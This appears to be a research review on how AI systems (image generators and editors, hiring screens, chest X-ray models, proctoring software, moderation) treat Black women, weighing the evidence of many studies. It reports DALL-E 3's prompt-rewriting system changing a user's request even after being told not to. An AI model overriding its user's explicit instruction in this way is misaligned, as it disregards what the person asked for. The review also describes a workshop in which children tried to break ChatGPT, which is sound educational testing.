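Image generators differ widely in how light they make Black people's skin. Mucher and colleagues measured skin lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Faces classified as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's pictures, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. The study had no benchmark for skin tone, so it doesn't show which model is most realistic. In Flux's pictures of Black workers, skin tended to be lighter in some jobs associated with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant. In all three models, Black faces also resembled one another more than faces within other racial groups did.

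Programs that edit photographs offer a clearer test because the original shows what the person looks like. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three openly available editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to present the person as a senior executive. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender. The editors lightened the skin in 72 to 75 percent of edits of Black and Indian people, compared with 44 percent for white people. Brighter lighting may explain some of this, since white people's skin also became lighter, but it does not by itself explain a gap of about 30 percentage points, though darker skin does have more room to lighten. Only six of the 84 portraits showed Black women, and Seo and colleagues did not report results for them separately.

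In a larger test that separated results by skin tone and gender, Black women did not consistently fare worst. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) examined about a million pictures from six AI image editors. Dark-skinned men got the most unrequested changes. One editor, Flux-Dev, preserved faces poorly overall and dark-skinned women's faces worst. A score of resemblance to the real person fell by 89 to 90 percent for dark-skinned women, about 85 percent for dark-skinned men and 84 percent on average for everyone. Another editor, Qwen-Edit, did worse with women than with men, and usually worst with light-skinned women. The skin-tone results include only 39 photographs of 15 dark-skinned women.

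None of these studies measured whether generators narrow Black women's noses or lips, but Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about faces in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They asked 27 generators for images of people from 14 racial, ethnic and national groups, then scored the faces with three programs that predict how attractive people will find a face. Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three with all three programs.

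The scoring programs may favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. With the two main programs, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures, so the programs' bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for skin lightness, apparent age and other features. The gap was larger among men than among women, so here too Black women were not the worst-treated group relative to white people of the same gender.

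Generated faces can also affect how people judge real ones. In an experiment with 570 adults, people who had seen job applicants with very attractive AI-made faces chose 72.5 percent of a later set of real applicants for interview. People who had seen only real faces chose 77.4 percent of the same applicants. These figures combine applicants of all races, so they do not show whether the effect was larger for Black women.

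### Textured hair

There is much less systematic evidence about hair. None of the audits above tested whether a generator can draw braids, locs or an afro correctly. One badly drawn set of braids shows that a generator can get braids wrong, but not that it does so more often than with straight styles.

The closest test is Nair and colleagues' study of photo editors. When asked for a bob cut, three of the editors frequently straightened the person's hair as well. When asked only for curls, some also turned the hair brown. The study did not report these changes by race, so it is an inference that a Black woman trying out a shorter style could lose her natural texture without asking to.

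Research on the 3D hair used in films and games has documented this problem for longer. *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research* (2021) listed how to simulate and draw kinky hair efficiently among its open questions, noting that kinky strands collide differently from straight ones. *HAAR* (2023) introduced a program that makes 3D hairstyles from written descriptions, but reported that some styles came out with too little curl and suggested adding more varied samples of curly hair. *DiffLocks* (2025) found that two earlier programs could not correctly reconstruct afro-like styles from a photograph, and presented a method that handles a wider range of styles.

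Programs that build hair strand by strand work differently from ordinary image generators, which learn from pictures, so one kind may succeed where the other fails. A proper audit would ask current image generators for named styles, such as box braids or Bantu knots, and have hairdressers who work with textured hair judge the results.

### Whether the labels are reliable

Audits of image generators can only measure the race and gender that viewers, or software that imitates their judgments, assign to a generated face. The face belongs to no real person, so there is no true race or gender to check those labels against. The labels are still useful because stereotypes spread through viewers' impressions, but auditors need evidence that different viewers would assign the same ones.

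Mucher and colleagues had two people classify 300 of the pictures. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.79. Their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.72. Agreement on who looked Hispanic was much weaker, partly because Gemini often labeled faces "Hispanic" that the people called white. Gender labels are usually more consistent. Saeed, Raza and colleagues found over 93 percent agreement in a check of 500 pictures in *Beyond Content* (2025).

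*Gender Shades* showed that a gender classifier with good overall accuracy can have a much higher error rate for darker-skinned women. If a program used to label generated images still misgendered these women often, it would count some Black women as Black men and overstate how rarely Black women appear.

Race labels and skin-tone measurements can also conflict. In Balestrio's audit, GPT's pictures contained almost no skin of the three darkest types, although the software classified 38 of the people as Black. Gemini's pictures included some dark brown skin, but the software classified no one in them as Black. Balestrio warns that lighting and make-up affect the skin-tone measurements.

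Labelling errors would not explain the largest gaps. If 7 percent of Gemini's 1,600 pictures, or 112, had shown Black women, even software that recognised only one in ten of them as Black would have found about 11. Ordinary labelling errors could, however, create or erase a gap of a few percentage points.

Human and AI ratings may also agree on a pattern but not its size. In Seo and colleagues' study, human raters confirmed the difference between racial groups, but their scores showed much less skin lightening overall than the AI scores. The study used a five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin. For the same pictures from one editor, the average score was 3.22 from human raters and 3.64 from AI raters.

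### Changing the training data

One remedy is to train generators on more pictures of Black women, in more roles and with more hairstyles. This changes what the model learns, but developers have to collect and label the pictures and retrain the model. They must also decide how often each group should appear, which again requires choosing a benchmark.

Adding pictures to balance a training set may not be enough, because developers could lose that balance when they filter the set for attractive pictures. Alvero and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of programs that do this filtering, which found that they score pictures of some demographic groups as higher quality than pictures of others.

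Users can also describe the person in more detail. Seo and colleagues added descriptions of features such as skin tone, nose, lips and hair to their editing instructions. Scores for unwanted racial change fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people on a five-point scale. The exact size of the improvement is doubtful, because the reported reductions would require a starting average of at least 1.87, but the paper gives 1.62 for that editor. The editors also became worse at making the requested change. With this remedy, the people whose faces the editors are most likely to alter have to do the extra work.

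### Rewriting requests and the Gemini episode

A company can change an image generator's results without retraining it by having software rewrite each request before the generator receives it. When Hammad and Sowah asked DALL-E 3 for "A Doctor", the system turned the request into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they told the system not to change their words, it rewrote the request anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man.

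DALL-E 3 rewrites users' prompts before generating images, which can reverse a gender gap. It drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 professions that Hammad and Sowah tested. Women made up 82 percent of its surgeons, while 98 percent of the surgeons drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men. The study did not count Black women, and the rewriting software could also leave them out if it rarely adds them to prompts.

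The method fails badly when a request has a historically correct answer. Hammad and Sowah recount that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate people in February 2024 after a backlash over pictures of Black men as Nazis, which they describe as an attempt at inclusion that went too far. These examples do not show how often Gemini made such pictures. Even one is an error under any benchmark because it misrepresents history, whereas no single picture of a doctor is inaccurate for showing a Black woman. Smith and colleagues cite a different concern, that AI systems may correct for bias by censoring parts of Black history.

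By January 2026, Balestrio had sent 1,600 requests to a later Gemini model, and his software classified nobody in the resulting images as Black. The model and the requests were different, so this does not prove that Google overreacted to the criticism. He also used Google's version for software developers, and a consumer app may add its own instructions.

Mucher and colleagues argue that an American public body that required AI companies to meet racial targets might violate the companies' right to free speech. They suggest publishing measurements instead, so that a school district can choose a generator based on its own idea of fair representation. Companies could also show users the rewritten request and let them edit it. A teacher could then keep the additions to get a varied set of doctors, but remove them when preparing a lesson on Nazi Germany.

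## Decision records: hiring, medical imaging and exam monitoring

Records of a system's output on real people can show how many Black women it rejected, which name-swap experiments cannot. But real people differ in far more than their names, so these records are better evidence of who got worse results than of the cause.

### One vendor's hiring recommendations

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information but could not veto the findings.

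Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job, using random profiles from its database for comparison. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", as the company does when it publishes results.

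On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. The researchers treat this as equivalent to rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, more than an employer could realistically read. They had no data on whom the employers interviewed or hired.

### How pooling can hide a gap

American employment guidance compares groups by the impact ratio, here a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants' applications and 58.3 percent of white applicants', a ratio of 0.90, which is acceptable under the guidance. Earlier research by pymetrics reached a similar conclusion.

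Bommasani and colleagues object that the guidance was meant for individual jobs, not for a vendor's whole business. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the problem with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse work but not for finance. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
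|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 0.89 |

The pooled ratio passes even though a Black applicant for the finance job is far less likely to get through than a white one, and the warehouse job does not help her if she wants to work in finance.

Of the 772 real positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 percent) had adverse impact on them. Without a correction for testing so many positions, the number would be 136. The 82 positions were popular and received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9 percent of the total. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most-selected racial group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

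Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the real jobs probably offset each other less fully than the invented ones. Many fairly even positions probably diluted the uneven ones instead.

### Results for Black women

The main results are by race alone, but an appendix also divides each racial group by sex.

| | Applications recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
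|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 8 (1.2%) | 2.7% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 9 (1.3%) | 4.3% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.9% |

Black women fared worst on some measures but not others. Their pooled recommendation rate was slightly higher than Black men's and Asian women's, and fewer positions had adverse impact on them than on Black men. But 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions that had adverse impact on them, the highest share for any group. Equal treatment in those positions would have moved 7,838 more of their applications forward, about one in nine of all the applications Black women made.

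Each group is measured against the most-selected one, so dividing the groups by sex changes the comparison. The gap between 43.8 percent for Black women and 25.9 percent for Black people as a whole therefore does not show that Black women fared much worse. If a model recommends 50 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.83. If that white figure combines 56 percent of women and 64 percent of men, the same 50 percent has a ratio of 0.78 and fails. This helps explain why the figures for Black women and Black men are both above 25.9 percent.

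The pooled rates show no extra penalty for Black women, since the racial gap was 5.2 percentage points among women and 6.3 among men. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that the disparities followed race and were similar for both sexes.

The count of 56 positions is probably an underestimate because the number of Black women who applied for each position was small. The records contain about 68,000 applications identified as coming from Black women, an average of 39 per position. With 39 applicants, if Black women were recommended at exactly four-fifths the rate of white applicants, the difference would usually not be statistically significant. Moore's lawyers also had the problem of small numbers in the helicopter company case.

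### What the hiring records leave open

The models did not receive applicants' names, so Black-sounding names cannot explain these gaps. The gaps appeared among real applicants even though pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before use. Outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected.

The records do not show why. One possible cause is the employer's choice of current employees as examples, which is its main influence on the model. If a firm employs few Black women, its model has few examples of how successful Black women play the games. Black and white applicants for a particular job may also have differed in skills or experience, which an experiment could have held equal. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of whether the games predict good work.

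Adverse impact is therefore grounds for investigation, not proof of illegal discrimination. Much of the data may fall outside American law, since only 16 percent of applicants were recorded as living in the United States and more than half had no country recorded. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

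About 60 percent of applicants had no race recorded, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm because they had to leave out positions with too few answers. They very likely did undercount the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that allowed the question differed from those that did not.

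Records that follow one person across several employers can also show whether that person is rejected repeatedly, which a test of a single employer cannot. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. The company stored game results for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against someone in several applications. Only 522 people made ten applications, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. The study does not report how many of the people rejected from every position were Black women.

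### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Hospitals are interested in software that sorts X-rays so that doctors see the sickest patients first. If the software wrongly labels a sick woman healthy, she waits longer. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

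Only one of the collections, from a Boston hospital, recorded race. In that collection, the models missed disease more often in women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Black women, though the smallest groups did not always have the highest rates. In a different collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the models missed disease more often in men than in women.

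In the groups where the models missed more disease, they were also less likely to label a healthy person ill. They were therefore more likely to label X-rays from those groups healthy, whether or not the patient had a disease. If the models had simply been worse at reading those X-rays, they would have made more errors of both kinds.

The groups rank differently when the measure is how often "no finding" is wrong, which is what doctors who see that result want to know and which depends partly on how common disease is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients are ill and a model misses 60 of them, or 30 percent, while 500 of 1,000 old patients are ill and it misses 100, or 20 percent. If it correctly clears 720 healthy young people and 400 healthy old people, "no finding" is wrong for 8 percent of the young people who get it and 20 percent of the old. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this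 kind of reversal by age and sex. For software that decides who waits, the share of sick people missed matters more.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a newer kind of model called CheXzero. It learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without anyone labelling the diseases. This might avoid some human bias in the labels, although people also write the reports. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, at detecting three conditions. But for all three conditions, the gap in missed disease between Black women and white men was larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists.

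That comparison with radiologists rests on very few Black women. Black patients account for 5.4 percent of the full Stanford collection. If the 666 test images had the same share, about 36 of them showed Black patients of either sex, and only some of those patients had any given disease. The study's extremely small p-values probably come from resampling the same images 1,000 times, which adds no new patients. The Boston collection provides stronger support, with 55,611 images of Black patients. CheXzero missed disease more often in Black women there too, though that test had no radiologists for comparison. Comparing Black women with white men combines the effects of race and sex, so it cannot show an effect on Black women beyond those two.

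These studies measure errors on real patients' images, which name-swap experiments cannot do. Because nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray and leave the rest alone, the studies compare different people with different illnesses. Yang and colleagues suggest that one cause of the gaps may be that CheXzero uses race as a shortcut. A simple program could identify Black women's X-rays from the model's internal representation of the images much better than chance, while radiologists could barely guess race. This shows that the model encodes race but does not prove that it uses race as a shortcut. When the researchers told the model the patient's race or sex, the gaps shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

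The labels may be another cause. For most of the images, software extracted the diagnosis from a radiologist's report. As with the school suspension records, a model that repeated the mistakes in those reports would still score well. If doctors had overlooked disease in some Black women, the true gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

Setting a separate threshold for each group could even out the errors, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn against relying on this. A small group such as young Black women may have too few patients for a reliable threshold, and evening out the error rates may make the model worse for other patients. Both studies tested research models on stored images. They establish a risk to Black women if hospitals adopt such models, but do not show that any woman's treatment was delayed.

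### Exam-monitoring software

The evidence on exams comes from Respondus Monitor, a product in actual use that records students through their webcams while they take a test at home. It flags events such as a face disappearing from view and gives each student a low, medium or high priority for the instructor's review. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, collected its reports on 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020.

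Students with darker skin got an average of 6.1 flags per exam, compared with 1.9 for those with medium skin and 1.2 for those with lighter skin. They were also more likely to get a medium or high priority. The software detected their faces for less of the exam:

| Average share of the exam with a face detected | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 78% (24 students) | 81% (17) |
| Medium skin | 88% (120) | 87% (67) |
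| Lighter skin | 92% (89) | 94% (40) |

Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that women with the darkest skin faced the greatest bias. These women had 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women, and statistical tests more often found a significant difference for darker-skinned women than for darker-skinned men. But with only 17 men in that group, the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Flag counts also vary widely, so a few students with dozens of flags could have raised the average for 24 women. The table suggests a large effect of skin tone and, at most, a small additional one for women. The study had too few students to analyze sex and race together, so it has no figure for Black women specifically.

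The researchers then checked whether the flagged students had behaved differently. They watched the 298 recordings still available and saw possible cheating in 12, none of them of a Black student, so cheating does not explain the extra flags. The software had given eight of those 12 students a low priority, which made its flags a poor guide to cheating. Students' movements and background noise also did not differ significantly between groups.

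Some of the gap may come from students' surroundings. Those with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. Darker-skinned women also had more internet interruptions than any other group. A laboratory test could measure how much the software itself contributes by giving everyone the same lighting, camera and connection. The Louisville records show the results instructors see when students use the equipment they actually have.

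They do not show what the instructors did next. The university told the researchers that the software's reports had supported three cheating allegations but were not the main evidence in any of them. The software can also harm students who are not accused of cheating, because instructors can set it to interrupt a student whenever it stops detecting her face. Companies have advised students with darker skin to use more light. Yoder-Himes and colleagues object that this advice singles them out just before a test, when a reminder of a stereotype can lower performance.

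The company may have changed the product since 2020. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) found that other exam-monitoring software also flagged some skin tones more readily than others.

### Rules on reporting race and sex together

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, which gives a separate figure for Black women. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 75 of 164 Black women, an impact ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for Black men.

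The rules have several gaps:

- The auditor may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The only group below 0.8 in the city's own example is Native American women, who make up 0.7 percent. Black women were about 1.6 percent of all applicants in the pymetrics records, but 3.9 percent of those whose race was known, so their inclusion could depend on how the auditor counts.
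- The example pools applicants from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues criticise this because it can hide adverse impact in individual jobs.
- For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could have a much larger gap than the audit shows.
- The law applies only when the tool's output outweighs or overrules every other factor, or is the only one. Employers judge for themselves whether that describes them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that this has limited the law's effect.

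DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, says the law does not require employers to act on an audit's findings, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

The federal government is withdrawing the guidance behind the 0.8 standard. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's rules on disparate impact unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the standard. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

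Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still face claims over unequal results, because that liability does not depend on the guidelines. But the data may become scarcer, because the EEOC also plans, according to the law firm Seyfarth, to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. New York takes its audit categories from one of those reports, so the city may have to define its own.

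The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk by default, which brings duties such as risk management. Those duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. New York requires employers to publish selection rates by race and sex together, but the Act does not.

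## Surveys, interviews and workshops with Black women and girls

Researchers have asked some Black women and girls, often in small workshops, what they noticed about AI systems and how they coped. Records of a system's decisions show only how it treated Black women. Most participants were American volunteers, so their accounts can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

### Girls as designers of AI

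Jaemarie Solyst, a researcher at the University of Washington, has led several of these workshops. In *I Would Like to Design* (2023), Solyst, Xie and colleagues worked with Black girls aged 9 to 12, who analysed AI systems and came up with ideas for fair and accountable ones.

*The Intersectional Divide*, Slater-Taylor's literature review from the University of Maryland, appears to summarize this study. It reports that the girls mostly understood fairness as kindness or equal treatment. They found it harder to grasp equity, the idea that people may need different treatment to get a fair result. They thought users and influential people should be accountable for AI, as well as its developers. Some gave their robots hairstyles like their own, which mainstream media and children's materials often leave out.

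The audits of image generators did not cover hair like the robots', since none of them tested braids or locs. The girls' idea of fairness as equal treatment is less useful as a guide to design, because in the British police test, a single threshold for everyone led to far more false matches for Black women than for anyone else.

In a companion study by Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2023), young people from several backgrounds suggested ways for users to give developers feedback. Researchers writing for the Mozilla Foundation make a similar proposal for Black women, asking companies to let users report discriminatory features. Solyst, Yang and colleagues also found that peers or adults could help young people who knew less about computing or society. This help is good teaching, but it makes it harder to tell which ideas were the children's own.

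### Trying to break ChatGPT

For *Critical AI Literacy through Exploring Generative AI Limitations*, Solyst, Pan and colleagues asked 11 Black girls aged 9 to 12 to "break" ChatGPT by making it say something wrong or something they disagreed with. The exercise took place on the first day of a two-week summer camp in a city on the American East Coast. All the girls had used ChatGPT before, and most thought at first that it could not make mistakes. One girl suggested this was "maybe because actual people made it, and they're intelligent".

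The girls sent 145 prompts, including sums, strings of emojis and questions such as "Will you be my boyfriend?" The researchers judged 34 of the answers unsatisfactory and found bias or erasure in nine. Five of those nine were responses to the eight requests for pictures, and the other four were responses to the 21 questions about slang and popular culture.

When one girl asked ChatGPT to draw a boy with dreads, it drew a white boy. It also gave the wrong origins for some terms from Black culture, or left out their cultural meaning. Auditors usually ask for "a doctor" or "a person", and might not think to ask what "clock that tea" means. The exercise was in effect a small audit in which Black girls chose the questions, although nine faulty answers are too few to estimate an error rate.

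The study provides much less evidence of how the girls felt. The researchers, rather than the girls, identified the biased answers, and they could not always record how the girls reacted or why they had asked a question. The families had chosen to sign up, and nine of the 11 girls already had some experience of programming or robotics. Other girls of that age may be even less likely to question ChatGPT's answers.

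### Designing clothes with ChatGPT

Older girls described the problems in their own words in a three-day fashion workshop. For *Grillz on a hijabi*, Solyst, Fong and colleagues (2025) recruited five Black girls aged 14 to 18 through a community centre in the Pacific Northwest. All five happened to be Muslim. Each girl invented a style, made a collage of it from pictures she found online, and then used AI, mainly GPT-4o, to produce a collection of five outfits. The researchers recorded the girls' screens and analysed 131 generated pictures.

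The girls complained that most of the models were thin and white. One said that ChatGPT kept producing white skin even when she asked for a hijab. The pictures also got Muslim clothing wrong. Hair showed from under a hijab, and abayas (loose full-length robes) exposed the chest. Prompts using "Khaleeji", an Arabic word for a person from the Gulf, always produced a man. When a girl asked for a model with no make-up, ChatGPT changed the whole face and made it look masculine.

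Much of the girls' frustration came from having to correct these pictures. One girl began with the prompt "gothic dress" and expanded it to "long red gothic spooky web dress". She added "modest" because the dress was too revealing, then "poc", for person of colour, because all the models so far had been light-skinned. She finally replaced "poc" with "hijab", which produced a suitably modest dress. Another girl wanted a woman in a hijab wearing black grillz (decorative tooth covers). ChatGPT kept giving the woman dark make-up or black lipstick, and the girl had to reword the request repeatedly.

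An auditor who looked only at the final picture would count both attempts as successes. They would miss the extra time and the fact that the girls had to replace words they normally used with ones the system could interpret. They would also need to know how people wear a hijab to notice that visible hair was a mistake.

Some of this effort had nothing to do with race or religion. A girl who wanted a style called "fairycore" got pictures of fairies, and another who wanted subtle fruit prints got pictures of fruit. White girls might have had the same trouble, though the workshop had no comparison group to check this. But they would not usually have had to ask for a model who looked like them.

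The girls also offered explanations for the bias. One said that white women dominate modelling, "so that is all the AI knows", and another blamed the people who collect the data. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had taught the girls about training data and shown them examples of biased AI at the start, so they were partly applying the lesson. The saved pictures are better evidence of the fault itself, but Solyst and colleagues do not say how many of the 131 had it.

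The girls also found uses for the technology. One could not find pictures of spiky scarves on Google and thought AI would be useful for making them. The girl who wanted black grillz was delighted when she finally got them.

Newer projects with Black girls also focus on learning and creativity. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) is a case study of a storytelling programme in which girls used AI to research Black figures and develop characters and "What if?" stories. *Using Quantitative Ethnography to Model How Black Girls Develop Sociocritical AI Literacies*, presented at a conference in April 2026, studies how middle-school girls learn to criticise and redesign AI. Such projects can show what girls are able to do with support, but they are not designed to measure how often AI harms girls who use it alone.

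### Adults using speech and writing tools

Interviews and workshops with Black adults have covered tools that the girls' workshops did not. Smith and colleagues cite workshops on speech technology that Robin Brewer, Christina Harrington and Courtney Heldreth ran with older Black adults. They also cite research by Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues on how Black people use AI writing tools. Another team tested an AI tool about Alzheimer's disease meant for Black Americans, and the title of the team's paper quotes the complaint "I don't see anything specifically about Black/African Americans." As Smith and colleagues summarise them, these studies concern Black people in general and report no separate findings for women.

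Interviews are particularly important for studying speech recognition, because people can adapt how they talk when a program makes mistakes. If a woman changes her accent or avoids certain words when she dictates a message, the program's word error rate will fall, but the rate does not measure her effort or her irritation at having to talk differently. The speech recognition test described earlier used recordings of people talking to interviewers, so it could not have detected this adaptation.

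An essay for the AI Now Institute is closer to an argument than a survey. Its author discusses what AI should be with four Black women she met through a series on Black imagination and technology. She argues that supposedly race-neutral AI benefits white people, and that developers should adopt "Black Women Best", an approach to economic policy that puts Black women first. Four women chosen this way can suggest ideas, but they cannot represent Black women's opinions.

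### Removed posts and reduced reach

Black women who post on social media have a different complaint, that platforms silence them. The fullest account is *Algorithmic misogynoir in content moderation practice* (Marshall, 2021). Brandeis Marshall, then a computer scientist at Spelman College, uses "algorithmic misogynoir" for the ways misogynoir, Bailey's term, appears online and in code. Content moderation is how a platform decides what people may post. Software typically screens each post first and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers.

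Marshall documents two cases in which a platform removed a Black woman's post or account:

- In 2019 Carolyn Wysinger, a high school teacher in California, commented on Facebook about the actor Liam Neeson, who had said that he once roamed the streets looking for Black men to harm. She called white men fragile. Facebook deleted the comment as hate speech within 15 minutes.
- On 26 April 2021 Twitter permanently banned Shana White, a computer science educator with more than 25,000 followers, over a sarcastic reply about the former senator Rick Santorum's remarks on Native Americans. She appealed, and Twitter restored her account that evening. It banned her again days later, and she announced her return on 27 May.

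In both cases, the material the woman objected to stayed up. Marshall argues that this is a double standard, in which platforms treat Black women who respond to racism as the troublemakers, and that platforms check replies more strictly than original posts.

The cases partly support this. Twitter reversed the first ban within a day, which suggests that it was wrong or too harsh. But Marshall thinks White's reply probably broke the rule on suicide and self-harm, and if so, the complaint is about the severity of the penalty. The comparison with Neeson is also uneven, because he made his remarks while promoting a film, so Facebook was presumably hosting reports of them rather than his own post.

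Neither case shows that software singled out a Black woman. Marshall acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how much of this starts with algorithms and how much with other users reporting Black women's posts. If platforms do check replies more strictly, anyone who often answers racist posts would lose more of their own posts, which could disadvantage Black women without any software recognising their race. Marshall's other examples concern hostility from people and companies, such as the harassment of Timnit Gebru on Twitter after she lost her job at Google. They are evidence of misogynoir online but not of biased moderation software.

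Marshall proposes that when a platform removes a reply, it should also review the post that prompted it. She also wants platforms to publish moderation data by race and gender, including whose posts users flag and which rules those posts broke. These data would help test her argument, although platforms would have to ask users for their race or estimate it. Researchers could also test it by posting the same harmless but borderline comments from accounts that appear to belong to different groups, much as they send employers identical résumés under different names.

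Reduced reach is harder to investigate than removal. A creator usually knows when a platform has deleted her video. If a video gets 2,000 views instead of her usual 20,000, she can't tell whether the platform demoted it or viewers were less interested, because only the platform has the ranking data. She may be right if she believes that the algorithm disadvantages Black women. The belief may also lead her to change what she posts or stop posting, which harms her even if she is wrong. Slater-Taylor cites a study in which Black content creators described racism from other users, from companies they worked with and from platforms' algorithms, and said that it affected their self-esteem and mental health.

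### What researchers have studied

Slater-Taylor's review gives some idea of how little of this research is about girls. Slater-Taylor searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computing research, for work from 2014 to 2024. The search combined 18 terms into 56 queries. These are the numbers of articles found by some of them:

| Phrase searched for | with "Artificial Intelligence" | with "AI" | with "machine learning" | with "big data" |
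|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black women" | 105 | 135 | 147 | 26 |
| "Black girls" | 20 | 23 | 20 | 4 |
| "African American women" | 19 | 15 | 21 | 5 |
| "African American girls" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One article can appear in several cells, so the numbers should not be added up. Searches for "Black women" still found about five to seven times as many articles as searches for "Black girls".

After removing duplicates, Slater-Taylor had 906 articles and selected 157, of which only 39 focused on Black women or girls. The other 118 either treated them as data points in a larger study or did not mention them, even though the selection rules required a mention. Mental health was a theme in eight of the 157 articles and social media in 20, so two of the main subjects that creators raise have had little attention.

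The review's totals are inconsistent. Its flow diagram lists 709 exclusions from the 906 articles, which would leave 197, not 157. The diagram then shows the 157 reduced to 29, but the text reports an analysis of all 157. The search also covered only one library, so it would have missed most work published in education or sociology.

Smith and colleagues searched more widely for research on generative AI, covering papers from 2010 to 2025 in five databases, including the ACM's and the preprint server arXiv. They found 223 papers and analysed 91, although the exclusions they list would leave only 73. The field is very new, since 62 of the 91 papers came out in 2025.

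Of the 91 papers, 52 evaluated models and 25 developed a dataset or benchmark. Only 14 involved Black communities directly, and only four, including one by Solyst and colleagues, asked them what they needed from AI, for example in interviews. The main results do not report on women or girls separately. The example search terms include "Black communities" and "Black Americans", so the search may have missed papers that mention only Black women or girls.

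Smith and colleagues also analysed 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports about generative AI and Black Americans. Of these, 25 cited systemic bias, such as discriminatory policies or working practices, as a cause, and 13 called for regulation. Among the research papers, 55 cited the training data as a cause and 30 gave no cause. The paper's table lists five research papers that recommended regulation, although its text says none did. Either way, researchers mostly proposed technical fixes.

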